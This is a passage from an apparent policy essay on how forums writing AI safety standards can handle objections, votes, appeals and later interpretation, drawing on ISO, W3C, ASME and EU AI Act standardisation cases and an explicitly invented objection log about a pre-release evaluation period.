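American regulators have a similar duty, which courts enforce. The Administrative Procedure Act explicitly requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but courts have long read it as also requiring the agency to respond to significant comments. Broadly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, could require a change to the rule. The agency can group similar comments and answer them together.

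In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court considered a Food and Drug Administration rule on heating smoked fish to prevent botulism. Commenters had warned that the required temperatures would ruin whitefish as a product, and the agency had not answered them. The court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish processor. It found that the agency had left a vital question unanswered, but did not find that the commenters were right.

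In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to put an air-pollution plan on hold. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to explain whether its limits still made sense if some of the states in the plan dropped out. The dissenters doubted that commenters had clearly raised that point. A log that quoted the original comments beside the answers would have made it easier to judge whether they had, though it would not have settled the law.

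Industry benefited in both cases. People who want strong safety rules therefore have a reason to insist on good answers to the companies' objections, since a court can overturn a rule if an objection goes unanswered. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the same duty would apply to its main regulations. However, an agency that fears a lawsuit may spend months answering points that would not change anything.

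| System | Who answers | What the objector receives | What can happen to an unresolved objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | The committee's secretariat | An observation on each comment | A country can vote against the draft, with technical reasons |
| ANSI | The organisation writing the standard | A written decision with reasons | All the voters see it and may change their votes |
| IETF | The working group and its chair | A reasoned explanation | The chair can go ahead if the group has answered it |
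| US agencies | The agency | A published response to significant points | The objector may be able to challenge the rule in court |

An AI forum could use ISO's table, add a column for reasons, and send unresolved objections back to the voters, as ANSI does. A private forum would still have no court to enforce its commitments.

### Six kinds of objection

The right evidence depends on the type of objection, so the log should record each objection's type. The examples below all concern the 20-day clause.

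| Kind | Example | Evidence that bears on it | What evidence cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | "The study you rely on measured calendar days" | The study itself, or a new measurement | Usually nothing |
| Infeasibility | "We can't give outsiders access without exposing the weights" | A trial, or a company that already does it | How hard a developer must try before it may call something impossible |
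| Cost | "Every release would lose four weeks of sales" | Accounts, staff hours and earlier delays | How much money a given reduction in risk is worth |
| Unfair burden | "Our larger rivals can afford the wait" | The cost as a share of each company's revenue | Which differences are unfair |
| Missing risk | "The clause ignores models used only inside the company" | Incidents, test results, or a plausible account of how harm would happen | How cautious to be about a danger nobody has observed |
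| Disagreement of principle | "Nobody should need permission to release a model", or "nobody should build this model" | None that would decide it | The main question |

A single working example can disprove a claim that something is impossible, but it may not show that everyone can do it. A company with ten employees may be unable to give evaluators secure access even if a company with 5,000 has done so. The smaller company's objection is then about cost or unfair burden, and the forum could help by paying for a shared testing facility.

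Objections that a standard omits a risk are the hardest to weigh fairly. The absence of accidents proves little about a newly trained model, but a critic can imagine more dangers than any evaluator could test for. The forum can ask the critic to describe how the harm would occur and what test would reveal it. It should not reject the objection because the critic lacks records that only the developer has.

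People often present a disagreement of principle as a factual one, because a forum takes "this is impossible" more seriously than "we don't want to". The chair can ask what finding would lead the objector to withdraw the objection. If the answer is "none", more testing would waste time. The forum should record the disagreement as one of principle, check whether its mandate covers the subject, and pass the question to whoever has authority over it. A chair can misuse this classification to avoid investigating an awkward claim about safety, so the log should show whether the objector agrees with it.

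The classification also helps reconcile Resnick's warning about trading objections with the need to bargain. Parties can trade costs and burdens, but they should not trade away objections about faults in the standard. A developer can accept more cost in exchange for a simpler reporting rule without misleading anyone. But if a critic drops an objection about a missing risk because a developer drops a claim of infeasibility, the standard may end up both unsafe and unworkable.

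### Two entries in an objection log

The entries below use invented figures to show how the procedure might work for the 20-day clause. The second entry uses the joint test described earlier, in which both sides agreed to use, as a starting point, the time evaluators needed to find 90% of the known faults in two older models.

| | Entry 31 | Entry 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Objector | A developer | A safety group |
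| Objection | The clause delays urgent security fixes | Twenty days is too short to find dangerous behaviour |
| Requested change | Exempt all updates to released models | Replace 20 days with 40 |
| Kind | Missing risk | Factual error and missing risk |
| Evidence requested | A list of urgent fixes from three developers over the past year, and new outside tests of any that altered a model's weights | The day on which each of three teams found each known fault, over 40 working days |
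| Evidence received | 46 fixes, of which 41 changed only surrounding software, such as filters. Five altered the weights, and one of those made the model more useful for cyber attacks | Of 40 faults, the teams found on average 34 by day 20, 36 by day 26 and 37 by day 40. Setting up access took the first four days |
| Disposition | Accepted in part | Accepted in part |
| Reasons | Users are in danger until a fix arrives, so it should not wait. A fix can also cause harm, so outsiders should test those that alter the weights. Exempting every update would let a developer release a new model as an "update" | The teams reached 90% on day 26, after 22 days of working access. The next 14 days revealed only one more fault |
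| New wording | "A developer may immediately release a change whose only purpose is to repair a security fault in a released model. If the change alters the weights, the developer must give the evaluator access within one working day and correct any new dangerous behaviour the evaluator finds." | "No release until an outside evaluator has had 22 working days' access to the model, counted from the day the evaluator confirms in writing that its tests can run." |
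| Objector's reply | Accepts | Does not accept; the forum sends the objection to all voters |

In entry 31, the developer correctly pointed out that the safety clause would itself create a danger, but the exemption it proposed went further than its evidence. Five fixes, one of them harmful, are a very small sample, and the forum should say so in the log instead of treating 20% as a reliable rate.

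Exceptions like this tend to shift the argument to who applies them. The European Commission's code of practice excuses developers from outside evaluation if their model is "similarly safe" or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A critic will want to know who checks those claims. The words "only purpose" in the new clause raise the same question, so the critic should be able to open a new entry about them.

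In entry 32, the forum settled on 22 days rather than 30, the midpoint between 20 and 40, because it noticed that four days of the trial had been spent setting up access. The new wording also gives developers a reason to prepare access early, since the period doesn't start until access works.

The safety group had good reason to remain dissatisfied, because the test used faults that someone had already found, and those are probably easier to find than unknown ones. Evaluators who find 90% of the known faults may be finding a much smaller share of all the dangerous behaviour in a model. No test on older models can settle this, because nobody knows how many faults remain hidden. The voters have to decide how much caution that uncertainty justifies. The entry also shows what kind of evidence could reopen the matter, such as serious faults that turn up after release in models that evaluators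 had examined for the full 22 days.

### How the procedure fails

A log of objections can look complete even when the answers in it are poor. People who took no part in the talks can check for this if the forum publishes the original submissions, the names of the people who made each decision and the dates.

A tired secretariat may reply "noted" or "outside the scope" to hundreds of comments. An outsider can check for this by picking 20 answers at random, separating them from their objections and asking someone who knows the subject to match them up again. If that person can't match most of them, the answers were too general to show that anyone had considered the objections. A short answer can pass this test, for example "no, because the trial found only one more fault after day 26". The outsider should leave out comments from a final ISO vote, because ISO's rules prescribe the reply "noted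 for future consideration" for all of them.

When a secretariat groups similar comments, a distinctive point can get lost. For example, if it puts 60 comments under the heading "the wait is too long", one of them, from a company with ten employees, may ask when the 20 days begin. A reply about the length of the wait would miss that question, although the starting date decided the number in entry 32. An outsider can check for such losses by marking each separate request in several original submissions and looking for it in the log. The secretariat can prevent most of them by asking objectors to approve the summary before anyone answers it.

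In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments in support of repeal, and one college student sent 7.7 million against it.

Resnick's remedy is to ask the people who write in for new information. This works when people recruited to comment have nothing to say, but a language model can now write a different and plausible reply for each of them. The chair therefore has to check whether a reply contains verifiable evidence. An outsider can test the reasons in the log by crossing out every reference to the number of commenters and seeing whether the remaining reasons still justify the decision. The number is sometimes relevant, though. If 200 small companies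 send real accounts showing the same cost, they have shown that the burden is common.

A single participant can also submit too much material. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that regulators' duty to consider everything encourages companies to send them too much. A 900-page submission can exhaust a small secretariat and every volunteer who tries to check it. The forum can limit the length of the main objection and put supporting data in an annex.

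**Chairs who judge their own drafts.** Drafters know why they chose each phrase, so they should explain it, but they may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong. The drafters of the EU code also decided what to do about the comments on it. An outsider can compare how often a chair accepts objections to his or her own passages and to other people's. A large gap justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bias, because better-written passages may attract weaker objections. For a stronger test, the outsider could ask two independent experts to assess a sample of rejected objections without telling them who wrote or judged each one. A convener can reduce the problem by having someone other than the drafter write each disposition.

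**Repeated objections.** A party that benefits from delay can raise the same point at every meeting. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told committees that new rules from October 2026 would automatically cancel any project not approved within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for international standards. The deadline should make committees work faster, but it also lets a party that wants no standard win by using up the time.

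Resnick suggests that the chair state the objection, summarise the answer and ask whether anyone has a different one. If nobody does, the group can move on. Whoever logs a repeated objection should link it to the earlier entry and record whether the evidence or the text has changed since.

Chairs can also abuse this rule by calling a critic repetitive when nobody has answered the critic's point. An outsider can check for this by following each link back to the first entry and reading the answer there. If that answer does not address the objection, the critic was right to raise it again, and the forum is responsible for the delay.

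## Deciding when disagreement remains, and allowing appeals

At the end of the invented log, the safety group still wanted 40 days and the forum had settled on 22. More meetings would probably not resolve this, because the two sides disagree about how much caution to take over faults that nobody has found. The forum still has to make a decision, and the safety group needs a way to appeal if it thinks the forum decided unfairly.

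### Ways to close a question

The quickest way to decide when disagreement remains is for the chair to declare consensus. The chair should do this in writing, listing the remaining objections and explaining why they do not prevent consensus. For the 22-day clause, the chair would need to say whether the safety group represents an important interest or only itself. Without written reasons, an appeal panel would have little to review.

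A vote is better than a decision by the chair if people doubt the chair's impartiality, since anyone can check the count. Separate chambers give each side a veto, which risks leaving everyone with the fallback when they disagree.

A forum can also adopt a text and publish the dissent with it. The International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules companies in most countries follow, publishes the reasons members gave for voting against a standard. In its dissent, the safety group might say that known faults are easier to find than unknown ones, and name the kind of accident that would prove the 22-day wait too short. Publishing the dissent would not help anyone harmed in the meantime, but a regulator deciding whether to adopt the standard would see the best argument against it.

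Optional clauses suit disagreements in which some developers are willing to do more than others. The forum could require a 22-day wait and offer 40 days as a higher grade, as long as each developer publishes which one it used. Customers and insurers could then favour developers that chose the longer wait. But an optional clause does not protect against a developer that declines it, which is why critics of the EU code objected when assessing discrimination became optional.

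Some questions are better left to a public authority, such as how much delay society should accept to guard against an unmeasured danger. That is partly a political choice, and neither engineers nor campaigners have a special right to make it. The forum can send the authority both numbers and the evidence, and apply the 22-day wait until the authority decides, so that nobody gains by delaying the decision.

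### Approval thresholds in ISO and in CEN and CENELEC

ISO's committees try to reach consensus on a committee draft. If there is doubt about whether they have, the leaders may treat a two-thirds majority of the participating countries that vote as enough to move on. The later votes, on the enquiry draft and the final draft, have two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the committee must be in favour.
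- No more than a quarter of all the votes cast may be against, including those from countries outside the committee.

Neither test counts abstentions. In the earlier example of 20 participating countries in favour and ten against, the draft passes the first test but fails the second. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to exactly a quarter and the draft passes. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore get a draft approved even when many participants oppose it.

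Both tests mattered when Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, went through an accelerated ISO/IEC procedure. It failed in September 2007, with 53% of the participating countries in favour and 26% of all votes against. The objections forced a revision, and countries could change their votes after a meeting to deal with the comments. In the 2008 count, 75% of the participating countries were in favour and 14% of all votes were against, so the standard passed.

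CEN and CENELEC instead approve a European standard if at least 55% of the national members voting support it and those members represent at least 65% of the voting countries' population. Abstentions don't count here either. If only the 27 EU countries voted, Germany, France and the Netherlands could block a draft that the other 24 supported, because they have more than 35% of the population. The 13 smallest countries could also block a draft, although they have only about a tenth of the population.

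A critic with limited time, or a company that wanted to stop a standard, would do best to approach the national committees in the largest countries. Losing a vote also matters more in Europe than at ISO, where an outvoted country need not adopt the standard. CEN and CENELEC members must adopt a European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones, even if they voted against it.

Both systems count votes by country, so they can hide a minority that exists in every country. If 40% of every national committee opposed the 22-day clause and each committee followed its majority, the international vote would be unanimous in favour. ISO and CEN-CENELEC are changing their procedures, so a convener who borrows a threshold from either should check the current edition of its rules.

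### Encrypted Media Extensions at the W3C

The W3C, the web standards body that hosted the Do Not Track talks, faced a harder dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). EME lets a web page use copy-protection software in the browser, so people can watch films from services such as Netflix without a separate plug-in. Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed it in 2012.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) joined the W3C to oppose it. In 2013 EFF lodged a formal objection to including such work in the working group's charter. The W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, had to consider the objection, and he kept the work in the charter.

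EFF then proposed a compromise. A 1998 American law forbids breaking copy protection, with only narrow exceptions, even when no copyright is infringed. A researcher who looks for security flaws in protected software can therefore be sued. Under EFF's proposed covenant, W3C members would have promised to use this law only alongside another claim, such as copyright infringement. That would have protected security researchers and people who adapted video for disabled viewers. W3C members already make a similar promise not to charge for patents that anyone needs to follow its standards.

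The members did not reach consensus on the covenant, and the W3C instead offered voluntary guidelines on reporting security flaws. In July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the remaining objections and approved EME without the covenant. He had argued that film companies would use copy protection whatever the W3C did, and that it was safer for viewers inside a browser than in separate software. He thought lawmakers, rather than the W3C, had to fix the law.

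EFF appealed, in what it called the first such appeal in the W3C's history. Enough members supported the request to force a vote of the whole membership in September. Of the 185 members that took part, 108 (58.4%) voted to approve the decision, 57 voted to reject it and 20 abstained. The W3C published EME on 18 September 2017. EFF resigned the same day, in a letter accusing the W3C of abandoning consensus.

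Excluding abstentions, 65.5% voted to approve, two votes short of two-thirds, and 34.5% voted to reject, well above ISO's limit of a quarter. The decision stood because the W3C's rule would have overturned it only if more members had rejected it than approved it. Members might have voted differently under a stricter rule, but the comparison shows that the choice of threshold can change the outcome.

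The W3C heard EFF's objection to copy protection itself and overruled it. Berners-Lee explained publicly what he thought would happen if the W3C refused to standardize it, and critics could dispute his prediction. The W3C gave a weaker answer on the covenant. The lack of consensus among members explains why the W3C did not adopt it, but does not show that researchers would be safe without it. Members could only approve or reject the whole decision, so those who wanted EME with the covenant could not vote for that.

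Supporters of EME had little reason to compromise. The main browsers already included it, so companies could have kept using it even if the W3C had refused to publish it. They would have given up legal rights by agreeing to a covenant, but would have lost only the W3C's approval if the vote had failed. The procedure gave EFF a hearing and an appeal, but no fallback that would have put pressure on its opponents to agree.

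An AI forum could repeat the W3C's dispute if it required outside testing but let developers sue the testers. It should hold a separate vote on protecting testers from such lawsuits before voting on the whole text. Since 2023, a council drawn mainly from two W3C advisory bodies has ruled on formal objections, which a single Director used to decide.

### The October 2025 measures for European AI standards

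The European AI standards raised a different problem because the rules changed during the work. A presentation published by the Council of the EU attributes the standards' delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. Some of those newcomers were presumably the kind of people critics wanted included.

The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC supervise all their committees. On 30 September 2025 they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the public comments on the requested standards, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). At their meeting of 14–16 October they went further and shortened two steps:

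- **Drafting.** A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
- **Voting.** A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, and then a second vote called the Formal Vote. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could now publish without the Formal Vote.

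These changes put critics in a difficult position. The working groups would see a nearly finished text. CEN and CENELEC said that if the enquiry vote was positive and there was no Formal Vote, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A critic who found a serious fault during the enquiry would have to persuade enough countries to reject the whole draft, or wait for the next version.

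Leaders of several of the AI standards projects objected in a letter that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They knew the work from running the projects, though they were also defending their own authority over it. The law firm CMS, in *Speed vs Safety* (2025), noted that the accelerated drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where consensus had been hardest to reach.

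CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the funded organisations for consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. Their case for speed was reasonable, since companies still expected their legal duties to begin in August 2026. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair had prepared an implementation plan to take account of the experts' concerns, but the newsletter does not describe the plan's contents.

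Lawmakers later postponed those duties, which removed much of the urgency. CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process* nevertheless makes the shortcut, direct publication after a positive enquiry, the default for all European standards from the first quarter of 2027. The technical committee must first consider all the comments, and a Formal Vote will still take place if it agrees to technical changes. The committee has six weeks to choose the next step, and publication goes ahead if it doesn't reply.

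This gives a committee in a hurry a reason to refuse good technical changes, because accepting even one means another vote. A forum could avoid that by holding a short vote on only the changed clauses.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard supporting the AI Act.

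That success is poor evidence that the small drafting group helped. The working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, before the new group could have affected it. At that time, the risk management standard still faced requests to reconsider its clauses, and the working drafts on datasets and bias were not expected until December. The boards had wanted the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and the first citation came in that quarter. Other standards may be closer to completion than this implies, because the Commission must assess a finished standard before citing it.

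### Appeals on procedure and on substance

An appellant may object to procedure, arguing that the forum broke its rules, for instance by failing to send the safety group's objection to the voters, or to substance, arguing that the decision itself is wrong, for instance that 22 days is too short. Most standards organisations are much more willing to hear appeals on procedure, because an appeal panel that can rewrite the text becomes a second forum with fewer members.

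| | ANSI | IETF | Formal objection under EU Regulation 1025/2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone whose interests the decision directly and materially affects | Anyone who disagrees with the decision | A member state or the European Parliament |
| Grounds | Procedure, including whether a technical concern got a fair hearing | Procedure, or a technical choice that seriously endangers the result | The standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover |
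| Who decides | The organisation that wrote the standard, then ANSI | The working group's chair, then up to three higher levels | The Commission, after consulting a committee or experts |
| Deadline for filing | Set by the organisation at first; normally 15 working days for an appeal to ANSI | Two months | None |
| Effect on the text | The organisation must finish its own appeals before ANSI approves the standard | No automatic suspension | A cited standard keeps its legal effect until the Commission decides |

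If the safety group proves that the voters never saw its objection, ANSI could send the standard back, but it would not decide whether 40 days is better than 22. A small developer could also get the standard sent back if nobody had answered its question about when the 22 days begin.

The IETF's rules, in *The Internet Standards Process* (1996), allow both kinds of appeal. A complaint goes first to the working group's chair, even if it is about the chair, and then to the group's area director, the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, and the Internet Architecture Board, in that order. The board can annul the steering group's decision and recommend what to do next, but it can't make the new decision. This division is good because it gives the appeal force and leaves the drafting to people who know the subject. Someone who thinks the rules themselves are unfair can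 appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation.

Governments have a stronger remedy in the EU, where they can formally object to a standard. The Commission can then maintain the standard's citation in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. After a withdrawal, the standard still exists but following it no longer gives a presumption of compliance. Civil society groups and developers can't lodge an objection themselves, so they would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to do so. A developer that employs many people in a country may find that country's government easier to persuade.

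It is hard to decide whether an appeal should suspend the text. If every appeal does, a developer can delay a costly rule for months just by filing one. But if work always continues, a critic may win only after the model has gone on sale. ISO compromises by letting work continue during an appeal up to the final vote. When Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed over Office Open XML in 2008, ISO and the IEC held back publication until they had rejected the appeals that August.

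An AI forum could allow 30 days to file an appeal and give the panel 60 days to decide it. The rest of the standard would take effect on time, and the panel would rule within two weeks on whether to suspend the disputed clause. If it suspended the 22-day wait, the 15-day fallback would apply. A developer that appealed could gain at most seven days per release, and critics would always have some rule in place. Nobody who drafted the clause or decided the objection should sit on the panel.

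### What the EU courts have decided

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice concern what happens when privately written standards acquire legal force. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that can swell, damaged a youth centre in Dublin. Their contract referred to a European standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret that standard, although a private organisation had written it.

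The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including its "detailed monitoring". That phrase later became central to the dispute over AI standards.

The Court applied the same reasoning to public access in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which two non-profits won access to four harmonised standards. It ruled that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them or protects them from.

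After these judgments, a critic or a developer can argue in court about what a cited AI standard means, and can ask to read it. Neither judgment created a right to appeal a committee's choice of wording. The Court also did not decide whether the public may see the committee's minutes and drafts. Someone would need those records to prove that the committee had ignored an objection.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards

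That gap is the subject of the European Ombudsman's inquiry 1974/2025/MIK. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in July 2025 about the composition of JTC 21 and the secrecy of its agendas, minutes and working papers. The Commission had told the group that the Commission was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how. In her opening letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

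The European Commission partly conceded that point in its reply of 12 February 2026. It accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and described its role before, during and after drafting as central. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and in February 2025 it had reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems. But it maintained that it had no power to interfere with technical content as long as the standards met the legal requirements.

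The Commission still refused to release the working papers. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes because a draft is not yet part of EU law, and that releasing the papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It had also told the campaign group that the department concerned did not receive agendas and minutes directly. However, in a footnote to the same reply, it said that several officials can open JTC 21's folders on the standards organisations' online platform.

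The legal distinction between a draft and a cited standard is fair, but it is a poor rule for consultation because the public gets access only once the text is law and the arguments about it are over. Some secrecy is defensible, since experts may speak more openly if nobody will quote them, but that is a better reason to remove names from the minutes than to withhold the minutes.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude developers from JTC 21 and deprive it of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it doesn't rule out publishing who employs each expert, because ANSI requires organisations to disclose affiliations without excluding anyone.

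The Commission also cited the public enquiry as a safeguard, since any stakeholder can comment during it. It did not mention that, under the October measures, those comments might be held until the next version. An annex from CEN and CENELEC likewise described the enquiry as "followed by a Formal Vote", although their boards had allowed JTC 21 to skip that vote four months earlier.

In her letter of 30 April 2026, which her office published on 13 May, the European Ombudsman thanked the Commission for clarifying its role but considered the transparency issues unresolved. She wanted the meeting she requested to take place before 16 June and cover how the Commission would handle requests for documents about the drafting process.

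On 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman can criticise an EU institution and report it to the Parliament, but cannot force it to follow her advice. When she made the request, sixteen months had passed since the complaint, and the first AI standard already had legal effect. A forum that wants its appeals to be useful should therefore publish its minutes, with names removed if necessary, while people can still change the text.

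## Interpreting, checking and revising the standard after adoption

Publishing the minutes helps critics only while they are still following the work. Once a forum adopts its text, grants end and volunteers go back to their jobs, but people keep making decisions about the standard. In the invented log, the forum let a developer skip the 22-day wait for a change whose "only purpose" is to repair a security fault. Someone will have to decide whether a repair that also makes the model faster qualifies. With a generous reading, a single letter can give developers back what they gave up during a year of talks. A strict reading could equally deny developers something the critics had conceded to them.

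### How a rival's employees used the boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which can burn or explode if they run dry. In 1971 the code required a device that cut off a boiler's fuel before the water fell below the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. McDonnell & Miller led the market for these devices. That year a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won one of McDonnell & Miller's major customers with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so that surges and bubbles in the water did not shut the boiler down needlessly.

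*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. One of its vice-presidents, John James, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. They decided to send ASME a letter asking whether the code allowed a cutoff whose delay let the water fall below the gauge before the fuel stopped. James and Hardin helped draft the letter, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

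ASME's main boiler committee passed the letter to Hardin to answer, not knowing who had written it. As a subcommittee chairman, he could reply without consulting the other members if he labelled the reply an "unofficial communication". He wrote that cutoffs with a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The question had concerned devices that acted too late, but his answer cast doubt on every device with a delay. An ASME employee signed the reply on the society's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller showed it to customers to suggest that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

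Hydrolevel found out several months later and demanded a correction. ASME then explained that a delay was acceptable as long as the fuel stopped in time. Many customers still believed the first letter. A few years later James admitted his part in it at a US Senate hearing, and Hydrolevel sued both companies and ASME. Hydrolevel went bankrupt before the trial.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. ASME kept fighting the case, arguing that it was not responsible for what volunteers did without its permission. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an organisation is responsible for people it allows to speak in its name, even if they are secretly serving someone else. The majority thought ASME was well placed to prevent such abuse and that liability would encourage it to do so. The dissenters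 worried that triple damages would punish a non-profit that had gained nothing, and might discourage others from writing standards. Hoke puts the final judgment against ASME at $4.5 million, which came much too late to save Hydrolevel's business.

### Who should answer questions about the text

Hoke, a lawyer for another engineering society, defends the presence of interested people on standards committees as long as the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests. Competitors on such a committee can point out when a draft clause is slanted. The defence doesn't extend to Hardin's letter, because he answered alone and nobody was there to object.

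Interpretation therefore needs a stricter rule than drafting. Nobody should help decide a question if they wrote any part of it, or if they or their employer would gain from a particular answer. The rule has to cover critics and evaluators too. For example, a testing company that charges by the day would profit from a reading that required more models to undergo the full 22 days of testing.

If the rule applied to a whole forum, it would exclude almost everyone who understands the subject. Instead, a small panel of people without such ties could decide after hearing from people who have them. Suppose a small developer adapts an already tested model for use in hospitals, and a larger rival asks whether the adapted version needs a new 22-day wait. The panel would publish the question with the names of everyone who helped write it, and give the small developer and any critics ten working days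 to respond. It would then publish its answer and its reasons. An engineer from the rival could explain how adaptation changes a model, but would leave before the panel decided.

The forum should also forbid "unofficial" opinions on its letterhead, since customers are unlikely to distinguish them from official ones. ASME and other standards bodies have since changed their procedures to require consensus on interpretations as well as on the standards themselves. Reaching consensus takes longer, and a developer with a release planned for next week may need an answer sooner. The panel could give the developer a provisional answer, publish it the same day and leave it open to challenge.

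### The EU's meetings with the code's signatories

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Membership is open to all signatories, and most have joined. Werner (2026) reports in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* that the taskforce can comment on draft guidance and discuss new research, and that the AI Office must convene it at least once a year.

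Critics have no seats on the taskforce, although it may ask outsiders for their views. Its comments on guidance do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. The AI Office publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members, and has promised to register each meeting and issue a high-level summary that leaves out commercial secrets.

One topic of the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, was the "marginal-risk" clauses in some developers' safety policies. These clauses cover what a developer may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. The developer might then go ahead with a more capable model of its own, arguing that this adds little to a danger that already exists. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told the companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances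 and with appropriate safeguards.

A critic would want to know what counts as exceptional and who decides. If one reckless release is enough, every other developer could use the clause as an excuse in turn. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German article, reports that the AI Office published its summary on 3 August, 17 days after the meeting. It adds that the Office set strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and describes the taskforce as an early-warning system for signatories. Critics can read the result fairly soon, but they can't reply before the companies have heard it, and a high-level summary is unlikely to show whether a developer argued for something looser.

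The taskforce's discussions also matter to developers that did not sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that these companies show compliance by comparing their own measures with the code's. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore have to compare its measures with interpretations of the code discussed in a taskforce it does not belong to.

Outsiders also can't easily ask the code's 13 drafters what they meant, because the drafters signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from revealing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

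The European Commission has handled one question more openly: who inside a company manages systemic risk. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment that requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report bases its interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, then turns the result into a checklist. A critic or developer who disagrees can identify the step they think is wrong.

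### The critics' forum and the next review

The AI Act gives critics a place in a different body, the AI Advisory Forum. Its 174 members come from civil society, universities and industry, and serve two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the forum covers the whole Act and gives opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board requests them. The forum does not decide how the code should be interpreted.

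The forum was also late. Applications closed in September 2025, but 30 organisations complained in April 2026, in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, that the Commission had still not announced the members or a first meeting. They pointed out that groups without contacts in Brussels found it hard to contribute in the meantime. The developers' taskforce existed by early February, so developers got a regular meeting with officials first, as they had with the workshops during the drafting. The Commission needed time to choose from more than 700 applicants, whereas the taskforce only had to invite companies that had signed. But the Commission could have delayed decisions of wider interest until both bodies were running.

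The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. It can propose updates earlier if the technology, the risks or experience with the law warrant them. In its FAQ, the Commission promises to share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign it, but makes no similar promise to the civil society groups that commented on the original drafts.

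A signatory can also withdraw at any time, so a developer that dislikes a proposed update can threaten to leave, much as it could refuse to sign in 2025, although its legal duties would remain. Two years is a long interval for this industry. David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety leader, observed that model generations are now only weeks apart.

A forum can reduce bargaining by agreeing in advance on events that force a review. For the 22-day clause, the trigger could be two serious faults discovered after release in models that evaluators had examined for the full period. Developers should have a trigger too. If evaluators find nothing new after day ten in 20 consecutive releases, the forum would have to consider a shorter wait. Either side could then reopen the clause by producing evidence, without the other's consent.

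### Checking compliance in the EU

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission says that with companies that signed the code, it will concentrate on whether they are following it. Companies that did not sign can expect more requests, because officials know less about what they do.

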